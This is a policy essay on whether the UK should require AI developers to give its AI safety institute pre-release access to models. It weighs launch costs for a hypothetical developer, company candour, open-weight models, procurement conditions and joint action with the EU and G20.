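Larkfield could delay the launch everywhere, which would cost about £80 million if the new model would earn £20 million a week worldwide. It could launch elsewhere and make Britain wait, which would put at most £23 million of sales at risk, and probably much less because its British customers would keep paying for the old model. Or it could leave Britain and lose £300 million a year. Even with four launches a year, making Britain wait would cost at most £92 million, so Larkfield would do better to stay.

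The figures are invented, and some circumstances could favour leaving. If Larkfield were short of computing power, leaving would cost it less, because it could sell the capacity its British customers had been using to someone else. The risk of a fine based on worldwide turnover could also outweigh a year's British sales. But a company that already gives the institute its models for months would have little reason to abandon its British customers because the law required four weeks.

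The more likely harm is that British customers would get some models late. This could be serious with a model that is good at hacking, because criminals abroad might be using it while British hospitals waited. Parliament could reduce the risk by letting the tests run alongside the developer's own, and by allowing hospitals, banks and security firms to use the model before the tests finish. Neither would help if Larkfield finished the model only a week before launch.

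### Would companies tell the testers less?

The officials' fear rests on the idea that companies are open with the institute because it cannot punish them, and would share less if a regulator could act on the information.

But companies have other reasons to cooperate. The institute finds flaws in their models for free, before criminals do, and finding them early would matter even more if a regulator could delay a launch. Drug companies ask Britain's medicines regulator for advice long before they apply for a licence, even though it can reject the application. Compulsion would probably make developers less open about problems they did not intend to fix, but more eager for help with the rest.

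Ritchie and colleagues recommended keeping the institute separate from the regulator, but described it as informing the regulator's work. A company's lawyers would want to know exactly how it would do so, and the separation would help with candour only if companies knew what the institute would pass on.

Separating the regulator from the institute would do little to change how Washington reacts. In September, when Britain had no AI regulator, the White House asked companies to hold models back from the institute. American officials who dislike foreign regulation may not care which British body is responsible for it. British officials' fear of losing access is therefore more convincing as a worry about the Trump administration's response than as a claim about how companies behave.

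A duty to cooperate that came with no power over releases would also give companies less reason to hide problems. They would be penalised for withholding a model but not for a bad test result. Companies would still worry about publication of the results and lawsuits from customers, but they already face both risks.

### Developers abroad and open-weight models

Parliament can pass such a law, so Reynolds's claim that no single country could is wrong if taken literally. He presumably meant that the law would not work. Byrne's reply deals with part of this objection. A company that sells AI in Britain has customers, contracts and income there, and Parliament can attach conditions to them wherever the company is based.

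The GovAI study supports Byrne more than Reynolds on this point. Companies trained most of these models abroad but kept some of them out of Britain, mainly because of data protection law. They would have had no reason to do so if they thought British law could not reach them. The study is therefore evidence that foreign developers take British regulation seriously, as well as evidence that regulation can delay a launch.

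The law would be weak against a company with no British sales, which is a particular problem with open-weight models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that these come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers, and that people get them through American platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A Chinese laboratory that gives its model away might have no British income to fine. Parliament could put the duty on cloud companies that run the model for British customers, but those companies would usually get the weights when everyone else does.

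The EU has still tried to cover open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI applies to both open and closed models. Because open models are so hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on telling users about the risks. Mistral has reportedly signed the code. This suggests that a law could influence open-weight developers that do business in Europe, but it is not evidence about those that don't.

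Reynolds could fairly reply that a British law would burden the companies that already cooperate without reaching those that never will. But in July, the leading closed models were four to seven months ahead of the best open ones at hacking. If the institute tested the closed models before release, Britain would have several months to prepare before anyone could download something similar. A law that covered only closed models would therefore still be useful, even though it could not prevent the release of open ones.

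### Does voluntary access already give the state what it needs?

Ministers' best argument for keeping access voluntary is the institute's record of testing models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If testing is mainly meant to warn the government what new models can do, voluntary access has mostly served that purpose.

It has done less about companies that show no sign of wanting the tests. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the Commons. She said the institute's analysis before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images" and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that policy discussions were continuing.

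Her example is hard to interpret because there is no public record of the institute testing Grok before its release. If the institute did test it, either the tests missed the problem or xAI ignored the result, and a right to test would have changed nothing. If it did not, Grok shows the gap that a legal duty is meant to fill. Parliament would need to know which happened before choosing a remedy, but under the voluntary system nobody has to tell it.

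Metreweli raised a different problem, the institute's limited resources. She compared its £80 million with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year. The institute's figure is about 0.004% of the global one. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since most of that spending has nothing to do with testing and a safety inspector needs less money than the industry it inspects. But a legal right of access to every new model would be of little use if the institute had too few people to test them, and passing a bill would not by itself provide more staff.

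### A duty that starts only on refusal

Parliament could keep the voluntary arrangement and create a legal duty that applies only when that arrangement fails. If the institute still had no working version of a model 28 days before the planned launch, a minister could issue an access notice, backed by a daily fine. A developer that had already agreed terms would never receive a notice.

This answers much of the worry about candour, because OpenAI and Anthropic could keep working with the institute as they do now. It would also give a company under informal pressure from Washington a reason to resist it. The possibility of a notice might be enough in most cases, since both sides would know during negotiations that one would follow if the talks failed.

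The institute would need to know when a launch was coming, so the law would have to require even cooperative developers to notify it. Parliament would also have to define refusal. Otherwise Larkfield could offer the public version of its model for two days and claim to have cooperated. The definition would have to cover how long testing lasts, which version of the model is tested and what help testers need. Those terms would make up most of an ordinary duty to cooperate, but this law would barely affect developers who offered more than the minimum.

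### Publication and purchasing

A public list of each model's release date and the date the institute received it would not require an Act of Parliament, and would reveal very few secrets once the models were on sale. Unlike a list of offenders, it would also give credit to companies that cooperate.

The list would need to include reasons, because dates alone would not distinguish a company that refused from one that had obeyed an American request. Publishing it would still give Parliament the evidence it lacks on whether a stronger law is necessary.

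The government could also refuse to buy AI from developers that withhold models from the institute. The state accounts for about 45% of spending in the British economy, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Only a small part of that is spent on AI, but developers would not want to lose hospitals, schools and government offices as customers. This would not be regulation of foreign companies, because any customer may ask to have a product checked before buying it.

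Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a related role for the institute, which would help set the standards for testing AI in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify private firms to do the testing. That would make purchasing conditions easier to apply without taking up the institute's staff time.

A purchasing condition would not affect a developer that sells nothing to the state. It could also stop a department from buying the best available model when it needed that model to defend its networks. The government would then have caused the loss of access that Reynolds fears, though only for itself. An exception for urgent security needs would solve this, as long as departments did not use it for every purchase.

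### Joint action

If Britain is too small to act alone, it could act with others. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach almost every frontier developer. It would also be hard to get, because both governments would have to accept outside checks on technology they see as vital to their competition with each other. A text that both could sign might be as loose as the Bletchley Declaration.

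A smaller group could move faster. Ten other countries have set up bodies like the institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and the UK government announced in December 2025 that Britain would coordinate an international network of them. The network is meant to improve testing methods and has no power to demand models. But its members could agree on a common test, so that a developer would not have to satisfy each member separately.

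The EU is the obvious partner because its market is large enough to change what companies do. *Looking ahead* (2025) examines how the institute could work with the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. It recommends that they coordinate on consistent measurements, who evaluates what, and how to interpret the results, but work separately where confidentiality or different priorities require it. Larkfield might then hand over one version of its model and one set of documents, and a single testing period would count in both the UK and the EU.

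A joint scheme would make staying away much more expensive for Larkfield, because the company would lose European customers as well as British ones. It would also give more people access to an unreleased model, and the US government might object more strongly to two foreign governments than to one. The EU can't currently require routine tests before launch, so Britain and the EU would both need new laws.

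Joint action would also take time. Open models may catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking by the middle of 2027, when Britain will be only halfway through its G20 presidency.
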